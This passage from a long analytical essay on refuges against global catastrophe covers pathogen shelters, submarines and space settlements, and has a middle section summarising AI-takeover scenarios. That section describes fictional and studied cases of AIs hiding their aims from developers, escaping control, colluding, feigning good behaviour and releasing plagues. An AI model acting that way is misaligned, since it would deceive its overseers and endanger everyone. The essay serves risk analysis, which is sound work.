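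A person can live in a sealed space for years in some circumstances. David Vetter, an American boy born with almost no immunity, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and plastic enclosures. But healthy people outside supplied his food, power and medical care. The shelter would also depend on people outside, and its designers hope the government will protect power workers so that the grid keeps running. Those workers would need their own shelters and a safe way to travel between home and work.

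As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete shelter. Before 2025, the work relied on a few philanthropic grants, and its leader had started a company hoping to attract private investment. A first test could use harmless particles about the size of bacteria. But directly demonstrating a 14-log reduction would mean releasing about 100 trillion particles outside for each one that gets in, so engineers would probably have to test the filters one at a time.

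### Pressurising ordinary houses

*Surviving mirror life*, a manual by a specialist in air leakage from buildings, proposes a cheaper approach, which is to pressurise existing homes with household fans and improvised filters. The goal is to remove 99.999 per cent of fine particles, or 5 logs, and to keep indoor pressure about 25 pascals above outdoor pressure. A wind of about 23 kilometres an hour exerts the same pressure when it hits a wall head-on, and windy places might need more, according to the manual.

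Many houses leak too much air for this. An older house in the north-eastern United States typically leaks about 4,000 cubic feet a minute at the standard test pressure of 50 pascals. It would leak about 2,500 at 25 pascals, assuming the common rule that leakage varies with pressure to the power 0.65. A North American furnace or air-conditioning fan moves only 800 to 2,000. Careful sealing could reduce the leakage to between 1,700 and 1,900, which the strongest fans might just match, though the filter would reduce their airflow. In leakier homes, the occupants could seal off a few rooms and pressurise only those.

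Five logs is far less than the inflatable shelter's 14. With a five-log reduction, four people would meet the 1 per cent standard only if the outside air contained less than about one mirror bacterium per 60 cubic metres. A pressurised house would be a poor defence against the dust-storm scenario, but it might still help if mirror bacteria were rare in the air or if it took many of them to cause an infection.

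### The four pillars

Shelters are only part of a broader proposal known as the "four pillars" of biodefence: protective equipment, sterilised buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures developed after a threat appears. The first three are meant to work against any pathogen, including one nobody has anticipated. According to the proposal's estimate, these three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

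About half of that would buy 30 million reusable respirators for essential workers in the United States, each letting in less than one particle in 100. When an illness spreads between two people who are both wearing one, the combined protection is 100 × 100, or 10,000-fold. This multiplication doesn't apply to bacteria blowing in from the soil, and according to the proposal, it is less certain that the respirators would be enough against them.

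For buildings, the aim is for a randomly chosen group of people to be able to reach 3 to 5 logs within two weeks, using instructions and available materials. The options include air filters, germicidal ultraviolet light and triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical whose vapour seems to kill microbes and be safe to breathe. The research would cost only $5 million to $10 million a year. Existing bomb shelters could protect about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and only until their food ran out.

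The four pillars proposal doesn't rely on shelters alone. People must still go outside to maintain power, water and food supplies, so sterilised buildings are of little use without protective equipment. The proposal seems a better plan than isolated bubbles for a moderate outbreak, in which society keeps functioning. Bubbles would matter most if outdoor contamination became too severe for ordinary buildings and respirators, but their occupants would then have the least help from outside.

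### The sceptical view in *Biodefense Shelters*

In August 2022 about 25 people met in England for "SHELTER Weekend" to consider how shelters could keep a pandemic from causing extinction. One participant, vaniver, later called the event a successful failure in *Biodefense Shelters*, because the participants examined the idea, found little value in it, and mostly stopped people from spending more on it. When the participants were asked whether they would live in a shelter or move their families into one, nobody raised a hand.

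The main argument against new shelters is that isolated communities already exist. If some islanders would survive a pandemic anyway, a new shelter only adds to the number of surviving groups, which is worth much less than creating the first surviving group. The most promising idea from the weekend was an island farm run by young people doing national service, under strict quarantine. Vaniver guesses that it is worth "nanowins or picowins", presumably meaning that it would improve humanity's chances by a billionth or a trillionth.

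That estimate is for the farm, and it assumes a disease that spreads between people. Sealed shelters could be worth more against mirror bacteria, because islands might not remain safe and the shelters might then hold the only survivors. But vaniver's practical criticisms still apply. Shelters that usually stand empty can have faults that nobody notices until an emergency. The inflatable design partly addresses this by doubling as a guest room or weekend retreat, although that use wouldn't reveal whether its filters provide 14 logs of protection.

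## Stories in which an AI releases a plague

Some writers on AI risk have combined rogue AI and engineered pandemics in fiction. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, the pandemic may come from terrorists or careless researchers, but in two other stories the AI plans the attack itself. A refuge might then have to protect people from the AI as well as the disease, because an AI that wanted everyone dead could go after anyone the disease had missed.

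### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the company OpenBrain finds signs in September 2027 that its model Agent-4 is working against it. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee votes 6–4 in October to keep using the model because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 might be able to seize power at the end of 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead.

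During 2028, the United States and China let their AIs run new industrial zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposedly to keep the peace between the two countries. By the end of 2029, the robot economy hardly needs people.

Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030 because people are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and they infect almost everyone without making them ill. It then triggers the infections with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

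This is a stealth pandemic with a trigger added. Without a trigger, the first people infected would probably fall ill before the disease reached the last, which would give some warning. But the trigger also requires Consensus-1 to spray people all over the world at about the same time. Anyone it failed to infect or spray would survive the disease, so extinction depends on the drones, which the scenario mentions in only half a sentence.

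### Clymer's mirror-image mould

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* describes a slower and messier attack. Clymer, who helped write METR's rogue replication threat model, calls the story his worst nightmare and not a prediction. He admits he had not studied biology seriously since high school. The story puts the attack in 2026, and nothing like it has happened.

An AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's computers. Copies of it escape onto the internet, earn money through remote jobs, trading and scams, and set up biotechnology companies. The companies' laboratory staff make a mirror-image mould, thinking they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. U3 plans to release the mould along with other moulds, bacteria and viruses. Making a mirror-image mould would be even harder than making mirror bacteria, because mould cells are much more complex.

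U3 expects that some soldiers, such as submarine crews and pilots rushed into emergency shelters, will survive the plague and could bomb its factories. It therefore tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range missiles. Then it releases the pathogens at 20 airports.

Families seal their basements with paper towels, and heads of state retreat to airtight underground shelters. U3 offers the governments vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender. Russia accepts, and the countries that fight on can't replace the weapons they lose. By January 2027 only 3 per cent of the world's population is alive. Many survivors can filter their air but are starving, and U3's human soldiers collect them.

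Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people. U3 eventually keeps the survivors in glass domes, where they live comfortably but decide nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki would classify this as permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to influence civilisation's future. A refuge could have kept more people alive without preventing that outcome.

### A digital parasite

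In another short story, the computers are destroyed instead, and most people survive. One night almost every computer connected to the internet burns out, and the electricity fails across the United States and possibly the world. An old laptop that was offline still works. Two months later, people build a new internet from old machines, and two months after that every computer on it burns out too. The cause seems to be a program that keeps rewriting itself and can't be analysed or removed. Ten years later people have cars, factories and governments again, but they live roughly as they did in the 1950s because every large network is eventually destroyed.

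The recovery in this story is implausibly quick. Life starts returning to normal after about a month, but by then a continent-wide blackout would have cut off most cities' water and food deliveries. The parasite also destroys the machines it lives on, much as a very deadly pathogen kills its hosts. It could persist only if some copies stayed dormant or spared their machines. The long delays between its attacks are more plausible, since they give it time to spread.

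The table compares what the three stories have to assume.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer's story | The digital parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI gains power | Governments and companies hand it over | It hacks its developer and spreads copies abroad | It exploits flaws in connected computers |
| How it makes the weapon | Left unexplained | Laboratory staff make it unknowingly | The parasite is itself the weapon |
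| Why nobody stops it | People have no symptoms until the trigger | Governments are fighting a war it started | It keeps changing to avoid detection |
| Who does its physical work | Robots | Recruited people, until robots outnumber them in 2031 | Nobody, though it needs computers that people build |
| What happens to those in isolation | Drones kill them | Many starve, and soldiers collect survivors | Computers that were offline survive |

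The two plague stories also assume that the AI's aims conflict with people's survival and that the AI can hide this conflict from its developer. The plague can succeed as described only if these assumptions are all true, although a different story might need fewer of them.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer (2025) explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he did the study with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They did not estimate how likely an AI was to try.

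They concluded that a nuclear attack would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. They thought a pathogen could plausibly cause extinction, but that this would be very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 alive.

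The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main limitation was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would need another way to kill them.

An AI might change the climate using industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which would leave isolated communities nowhere to go. But the AI would have to organise production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

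Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- an objective that involves causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to finish the job after society began to collapse

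The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. It thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The first requirement may be too strict. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the educational project AISafety.info, argues that an AI in full control could kill everyone as a side effect of expanding its industry. Consensus-1 likewise attacks people to clear land, without valuing extinction for its own sake. This argument is compatible with most of RAND's findings, but it implies that an AI could cause extinction without being hostile.

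The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have them make weapons under a pretext, and would have billions of years to finish. If so, isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle. But this reply assumes the AI has already won, whereas a plague is one way it might try to win. RAND's finding about isolation is more relevant to that earlier stage, when survivors might still fight back.

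### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the plague in *AI 2027* succeeds too easily. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer by 2029. He argues that if the leading AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

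Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, and he gives a range of about 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Measles has an R0 commonly estimated at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would leave R between about 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold cut would leave it above 1.

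The defences look better against a wildfire pathogen with an R0 of 5.5. Even if the tests failed to detect it, the other two measures would cut transmission sixfold and leave R at about 0.9. They would also work before anyone knew an attack was under way, if people had already installed them. Buterin would add continuous sequencing of viruses in the environment to catch a quiet attack early.

His argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks that neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*, and that it's easier to see how to defend against them. But the mirror-image plague in Clymer's story takes months and still kills nearly everyone, so omitting mirror life leaves a significant gap in his argument.

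The defences also depend on three conditions. The AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, it must not be able to hack the defences, and it must not persuade people that they don't need defences. Buterin is unusually optimistic about the second condition. He expects that software developers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in critical programs before releasing them, though an attacker with sole access to the best flaw-finding AI would have an advantage until then. To help meet the third condition, he proposes giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

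Buterin claims only that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking if it already had a powerful position to lose, not that people would win such a war easily. His argument seems persuasive while people could still retaliate, but less so once they no longer could.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody in the race ending knows how to make an AI loyal. The most capable AIs are all misaligned and cooperate with one another, and they would design any new sensors, medicines and software. They could put money into impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Protecting the power grid from hackers would not be enough for a country such as France, which would still have to defeat an army of robots.

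He also concedes that a real conflict would probably be less tidy than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single decisive strike. He agrees that defenders would have a better chance if superhuman AI took longer to arrive, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on one dominant AI.

Much of their disagreement is about whether a trustworthy AI would be close enough behind the leader to help. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too far behind. Tom Davidson replied that it might be close enough, because a takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader.

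That condition now looks more realistic than it does in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) says that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its scenario puts two of them only a month behind the leader. But at least one company would also need an AI it could trust, and Kokotajlo expects that making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind.

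More competitors might also just mean more misaligned AIs. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, warned that these AIs could overthrow people together and share the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by informing on the others. People could offer it a deal backed by the courts, whereas an AI planning a coup would have trouble convincing its partners that it would keep its word.

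Kokotajlo's reply is strong against defences that people would need a superhuman AI to invent, but weaker against simple ones that already exist. A filter or germicidal lamp installed before the first misaligned superintelligence is built would not depend on that AI's honesty, provided the AI could not switch it off remotely.

### Why an AI might need people

An AI that killed the people who maintain its computers would damage itself. It needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people still do most of the work of supplying them. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a reason not to release a plague or attack the power grid.

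An AI would need electricity more urgently than new chips. A long blackout could shut down a data centre within days, whereas processors last for years. Suppose a tenth of an AI's processors failed each year and it couldn't replace them. It would still have half of them after about six and a half years. Killing the world's power engineers could therefore disable the AI long before the loss of chip factories did.

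The dependence argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed, or to one that simply obeys an order to help make a plague. It is strongest for a capable AI with long-term plans of its own, the kind both stories describe.

Even that kind of AI would not need everyone. In Clymer's story, U3 stockpiles batteries, computers and machinery, and uses vaccines or hazmat suits to protect some recruits, who then run its factories. A reader of the story objected that 3 per cent of humanity could not maintain the necessary industry, so the AI would soon stop working. The main obstacle is probably that the 240 million survivors, though a large workforce, are scattered and hungry, and few of them would know how to make an advanced chip or the machines that produce it. U3's plan is much more believable for running existing computers than for manufacturing new ones.

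Robots would weaken the argument as they took over this work, but counting them can be misleading. If factories in *AI 2027* made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled their output every year, they would build roughly 30 million by mid-2030, less than one for every hundred of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If output doubled every three months instead, they would build about 270 million, or one for every 13 workers. The AI might still have enough, because robots can work day and night and most human workers provide things only people need.

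It matters more whether robots can do every job in their own supply chain, including mining, generating power, making chips and building more robots. If they still needed one component that only people could make, the AI would have to keep those people alive or stockpile the component. Once robots could make everything, the robot economy could replicate itself without people. *AI 2027* estimates that such an economy could double in about a year at first, and perhaps much faster later.

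The argument also implies that an AI's good behaviour while it still needs people is weak evidence of good intentions, because an AI that planned to attack them later would have every reason to behave well until then. In *AI 2027*, people trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without treachery, but it is only waiting until it is more certain to win.

### Survivors who have a pursuer

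A disease reaches people through air, water, animals or other people, and a refuge that blocks those routes can last as long as its supplies do. Unlike a disease, a hostile AI could search for the people inside and send drones or soldiers.

Some precautions against disease would make a refuge easier to find. A fan that keeps filtered air flowing needs power, and an underground refuge has to get rid of heat. A radio transmitter helps survivors organise but also gives away their position, so a refuge that stays hidden from a pursuer might struggle to contact other survivors. A submarine is hard to find but eventually runs out of food.

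The AI could identify the occupants before the attack. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggested that it could list everyone who used air filtration and send drones to kill them. Anyone who bought enough filters and food for a year in a sealed shelter would be easy to spot. The list would be much less useful if nearly every building had good filters, which is another reason to install them widely.

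*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that even if an AI ignored small groups in remote places because they posed no threat, its industry could still kill them, for example by overheating the Earth or covering it with factories. A refuge would then fail without the AI ever looking for it. People might survive if the AI cared slightly about them, or if something stopped it partway through its takeover.

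Hiding also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose there were 20 hidden refuges, each with a 5 per cent chance of discovery every year. After 50 years, one or two would remain hidden on average. After a century, the chance that any remained hidden would be about one in nine. This calculation assumes discoveries are independent, but a search method that found one refuge might quickly find the rest.

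A refuge would have a better chance if the AI attacked too early. If the plague killed the workers who ran its power stations before robots could replace them, the AI might shut down within weeks or months. People who had stayed hidden until then would no longer be hunted, though they would still have to wait out the disease and rebuild.

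## Refuges staffed in advance to rebuild civilization

People who survive a catastrophe may be too few, too scattered or too poorly supplied to rebuild. Some researchers have therefore proposed refuges where a trained crew would already be living when disaster struck. Jason Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes, knew of no such refuge in 2007, and nobody appears to have built one since. The case for building one depends on how likely a disaster is to kill nearly everyone, how many people are needed to start a new population, and whether people outside the refuge would survive anyway.

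### Why the largest disasters matter most

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, starts from the sizes of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event is larger than some size s follows a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k reflects how common such events are, and α, the power, reflects how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. The expected harm from events between size s and size 2s is proportional to s^(1−α), so small events do most of the total harm if α is above 1, and the few largest events do most of it if α is below 1.

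For deaths in war, Hanson uses an α of 0.41, so each doubling in a war's size adds about 1.5 times as much expected harm as the previous doubling. Wars that kill around a billion people would account for roughly 3,500 times as many expected deaths as wars that kill around a thousand. Terrorist attacks have an α of 1.4, so the largest attacks are too rare to add much to expected deaths.

This argument extends the curve far beyond the data, since no war has killed a billion people. Hanson acknowledges this and treats the power law as a reference case. His lowest power, 0.26 for plagues, comes from whooping cough and measles, which have never killed a large share of humanity. Beckstead points out that earthquakes, which Hanson also includes, can't get much stronger than magnitude 9.6 because rock breaks first. The Chilean earthquake of 1960 was about that strong and was nowhere near a global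 catastrophe.

Hanson expects most deaths in the largest disasters to come from the social collapse that follows. People usually cooperate because they expect to deal with one another again. In a severe crisis, they may gain more from stealing or taking a bribe, and expecting others to do the same makes cooperation even harder. In his main example, only one in 50 of those who survive the initial disaster also survives the collapse, so a refuge would have to last through both.

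### Reworking Hanson's estimate

The risk of extinction depends heavily on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster that is strong enough to kill most people will usually kill all of them. Hanson puts the chance of such a disaster at roughly 1 in 1,000 per year, using the curve for wars. If people differ widely, he uses

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

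where D is the number of deaths, S is the severity of the disaster and T is the population beforehand. When S equals T, half the population dies. When S is ten times T, one person in 11 still survives. The chance that fewer than 100 people survive is then only 1 in 500,000 per year. The two estimates differ 500-fold, and there are no data on near-extinctions of humans to show which is closer.

Under the second assumption, the chance that fewer than m people survive is proportional to m^0.41. The table extends Hanson's figure for 100 people to other group sizes.

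| Smallest group that could recover | Chance per year that fewer survive |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 660,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 million |

Halving the required number cuts the risk by about 25 per cent, as Hanson says. He also claims that reducing it from 1,000 to 10, perhaps with stored sperm or other genetic technology, would cut the risk 50-fold. But his own exponent gives a reduction of 100^0.41, or about 6.6-fold, so such technology would still help, but much less than he suggests.

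Hanson sees little point in preparing refuges for disasters to which everyone is about equally vulnerable, because such disasters would rarely leave a population close to the minimum needed to rebuild. This seems too pessimistic. A good refuge makes its occupants much less vulnerable than everyone else, so it could be useful even if people outside hardly differed in vulnerability.

### How few people could start again

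Hanson assumes that 100 people living close together would be enough, because genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. Jebari uses a minimum of 80. Ecologists often apply a stricter "50/500 rule", under which a species needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep adapting in the long term. The rule doesn't count children and older people, so the whole group must be larger.

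Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, think a single submarine crew of 155 could be enough, though they don't think success is certain. They report that birth defects are 1.3 to 1.6 times as common among the children of first cousins, which would raise the usual rate of 3 per cent to 4 to 5 per cent. Repeated cousin marriages in Pakistan have doubled infant mortality. A population with large families could withstand such losses.

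The Polynesian and American cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. The successful founders also knew how to live off the land, which few submariners do. One epidemic or failed harvest might be a greater danger to a group this small than inbreeding. Hanson thinks many thousands of survivors might be necessary if they were spread around the world and couldn't reach one another.

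Estimates of the recovery time differ even more. Turchin and Green think a crew's descendants might number several thousand after a century and a million after nearly three centuries, which would require growth of almost 3 per cent a year. Hanson expects growth at the pace of early farmers, whose numbers doubled every thousand years. At that pace, 100 people would take about 13,000 years to become a million.

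Hanson considers this delay minor compared with extinction. He would therefore put basic survival ahead of machines and libraries, since 100 people can't run an industrial economy. He suggests staffing refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could take turns inside and keep their skills fresh at home between stays.

### Protection against unforeseen disasters

Jebari bases his case for refuges on two methods that engineers use when they can't foresee every failure, rather than on a curve fitted to past disasters. One is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tonnes, engineers might limit it to 50 or even 10. Humanity's large population and wide distribution already provide a similar safety margin.

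The other method is to add safety barriers, such as refuges. Each barrier should be able to prevent the disaster on its own, and the barriers should differ enough that one cause is unlikely to defeat them all. By this standard, ten refuges with the same design, software and suppliers would offer less protection than ten that differed in these respects.

Jebari criticises Hanson for not requiring refuges to have a permanent crew. According to Jebari, Hanson proposed selling rights to enter a refuge, because their price would show how likely traders thought a catastrophe was. But anyone who used such a right might bring in a hidden infection.

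### Refuges cut off from the surface

Baum and colleagues propose that a refuge should ideally have "surface independence", meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface. This isolation would protect the occupants from both the disaster and desperate survivors. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space.

Food is hard to provide in all three places. A stockpile takes up space. Plants improve the air but may make the refuge more dependent on the surface. Chemical synthesis uses energy more efficiently than growing plants does, though the food may be less pleasant.

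Heat limits how deep an underground refuge can be. Turchin and Green note that rock gets about 25°C warmer with each kilometre of depth, so it may be 40°C or hotter below one kilometre. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat into the surrounding rock, or building near flowing groundwater or inside ice.

### Submarines

Nuclear submarines already meet many of these requirements. They produce their own power, oxygen and fresh water, the sea carries away their heat, and they are hard to find. Turchin and Green favour the US Navy's Ohio class, which they expected to start leaving service in 2029. Each carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes apiece. If supplies replaced the missiles and each of the 155 crew members used 5 kilograms a day, they would last

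1,416,000 kg ÷ (155 × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days

or five years. Equipment might fail before the food ran out. The longest known underwater patrols last about three months, and Turchin and Green think that corrosion and wear would require a major overhaul within five years at most. The crew could reduce the wear by staying in one place, and could surface once it was safe.

The table gives their rough estimates for seven designs.

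| Design | People | Time independent of the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines | About 1,000 | 3–4 months | Nothing extra |
| The same submarines, better prepared | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1 million–$100 million |
| One old submarine, converted | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| One very large "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
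| Fleet of about ten purpose-built submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| The same fleet, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

These cost estimates are not very consistent. Elsewhere, Turchin and Green say the ark might cost as much as $100 billion. They also say the newest US missile submarines cost $6 billion each, so $2 billion looks low for a purpose-built refuge.

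Stocking existing submarines with seeds, tools and practical books, and adding more women to their crews, seems the best value. When Turchin and Green wrote, so few women served on missile submarines that their crews could not have founded a lasting population. But these submarines would still be warships, and an enemy might sink them in the war that made a refuge necessary.

Turchin and Green estimate that submarine refuges would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity, depending on the disaster. They regard refuges as a second line of defence and would rather prevent the catastrophe.

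### Settlements off Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be far more isolated but far more expensive. Jebari starts from an estimate that a lunar base for four people would cost $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run. Scaling to 80 people gives about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, and he thinks the true cost could be two or three times higher. The construction cost alone is nearly $9 billion per person, compared with $3 million to $10 million per person for a converted submarine. Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by adding refuges to space missions that would go ahead anyway.

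An off-world settlement can't save humanity from a disaster that happens before the settlement can survive alone. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance over a century that everyone on Earth will die. If a settlement takes 30 years to become independent and then has a 90 per cent chance of outlasting such a disaster, it reduces the risk of extinction by

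1% × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 percentage points

rather than the 0.90 points it would achieve if it were ready at the start.

Becoming independent of Earth would be hard. Turyshev calculates that a growing settlement of 1,000 people would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident every year. Making this equipment locally would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Ships can reach Mars only about every 26 months, so one missed delivery would leave 52 months between arrivals. Researchers also don't know whether pregnancy and childhood would be healthy in low gravity. Turyshev considers lunar outposts supplied from Earth plausible within 10 to 20 years, but says nobody can yet predict when a population could continue without Earth.

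Distance also offers little protection against threats that travel with people or data. A ship could bring an infected passenger, and a software update could carry a worm. A settlement that still needed regular deliveries would find it hard to refuse either.

Turyshev argues that a settlement should be compared with what the same money could do on Earth. In his example, the settlement's extra cost is one-thousandth of the value placed on avoiding extinction, and measures on Earth would prevent extinction half the time. A settlement that worked 90 per cent of the time would be the better choice only if the chance of the catastrophe exceeded 0.25 per cent, and one that worked 60 per cent of the time only if the chance exceeded 1 per cent. If the measures on Earth worked as well as the settlement, there would be no reason to pay more for the settlement as a refuge.

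### Experience of long isolation

Turchin and Green know of no mass psychological breakdown on a missile submarine. They attribute this to careful selection, training, exercise and good food. But submariners know roughly when they will go home, and they expect to find their families alive. A refuge crew would have neither assurance after a catastrophe, and Turchin and Green consider people one of the weakest parts of their proposal.

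Successive crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000, with regular deliveries and constant help from the ground. Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, was closer to a self-sufficient refuge. Eight people entered it in 1991 for two years and grew most of their own food. Oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 per cent of the air, partly because soil microbes consumed it, and the managers had to pump in more. The crew were often hungry and split into two factions, but they completed the two years.

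In 1969, six of the 12 men at a British Antarctic station caught colds after 17 weeks without outside contact, and researchers never established where the virus came from. If a cold can reappear after four months of isolation, a short quarantine before people enter a refuge may not be enough.

### Beckstead's objection

Beckstead argues that humanity already has many places that could serve as refuges:

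- Switzerland had blast shelters for more than 85 per cent of its citizens by 1986.
- At least nine countries have bunkers meant to keep their governments running during a war.
- One private company estimated that 10,000 people had access to its shelters, which can support their occupants for six months to five years.
- The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, most with crews of more than 100.
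- More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and avoid outsiders.

These places have weaknesses. People might not reach a bunker in time, and one of the main US government bunkers was originally for men only. But Beckstead thinks a new refuge would rarely add enough to affect whether humanity recovered, for reasons that depend on the type of catastrophe.

| Type of catastrophe | Examples | Why a new refuge might add little |
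|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming destruction | Runaway AI, alien invasion | The refuge would probably be destroyed too |
| Limited destruction | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Enough people would survive without it |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, a nearby supernova | The occupants would emerge to the same problem |
| A period of intense killing | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bombs | Remote peoples would probably survive as well |
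| Global food crisis | Asteroid impact, nuclear winter | Other groups could guard a store of grain |
| Social collapse | Severe pandemic, world war | The refuge would hold a tiny share of the surviving people, food and skills |

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.26 years. The radiation would take about 35 years to fall to a hundredth of its original level, so a shelter with a year's food would be little use. Beckstead doubts that anyone could spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone, and notes that there is no public record of anyone building one of these bombs. Turchin and Green reply that Russia has returned to the idea with a nuclear torpedo, and that Beckstead underestimates the danger from engineered pandemics.

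Beckstead sees more value in refuges as a way to organise recovery. After a social collapse, a refuge might be the only place that had food, tools, skills and an organised group together. It might also preserve habits of scientific and industrial work that remote peoples don't share, and some historians think modern technology would never have developed without those habits. Turchin and Green likewise expect a submarine crew to help other survivors coordinate, even if millions of people survived.

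The disagreement with Jebari about unforeseen disasters is harder to settle. Beckstead expects them to resemble the known ones, so a refuge would rarely matter. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the warning about mirror bacteria, which might reach even remote peoples, came almost a decade after his analysis. A sealed refuge could help against such bacteria. But Turchin and Green think refuges would be useless if the living world failed to recover within 10 to 50 years, so the occupants might outlive everyone else but have no habitable place to return to.

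### A disease that spreads before anyone notices

Most of the existing refuges on Beckstead's list would protect people poorly against a stealth pandemic. Bunkers usually stand empty until an alarm, and missile submarines change crews about every three months. A staffed refuge could also let the infection in if it changed its crew too often.

The infection in the earlier example doubles every month, so if doctors recognise it only in month 30, about a billion people will already have it. The table shows the chance that a crew of 155 brings it into a refuge, assuming crew members are as likely to be infected as anyone else and no test can detect it.

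| Month of entry | People infected worldwide | Chance that at least one crew member is infected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33,000 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 1 million | 2% |
| 24 | 17 million | 28% |
| 27 | 134 million | 93% |

If a refuge changed crews every three months, the crew inside would have entered in month 27 or later and would almost certainly be infected. Longer shifts would help, especially if several refuges changed crews at different times. If four refuges used one-year shifts and staggered their crew changes three months apart, one crew would have entered between months 18 and 21, and its chance of carrying the infection would be at most 4 per cent.

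Slower diseases are harder to keep out. If the number of infected people doubled every six months, it would take 15 years to reach a billion, and only a crew that had been inside for about five years would have a similarly good chance of being uninfected. Few people would agree to shifts that long. A refuge might then need permanent residents, who would have to raise children there.

Earlier detection would help as much as longer shifts. If the sewage monitoring that Gopal and colleagues propose detected the pathogen in month 20, even a crew that had just entered would probably be uninfected. Every refuge could then close in time, but so could islands and bunkers, so a specially staffed refuge would have less of an advantage.

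Uncontacted peoples are the strongest part of Beckstead's objection in this case, because they might avoid such a disease without being warned, as long as outsiders stayed away. Beckstead accepts that an attacker could infect them from the air, or that somebody might engineer a disease to spread through animals. A refuge would be better protected against both, provided it was sealed and the attacker couldn't find it.

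### How much future generations count

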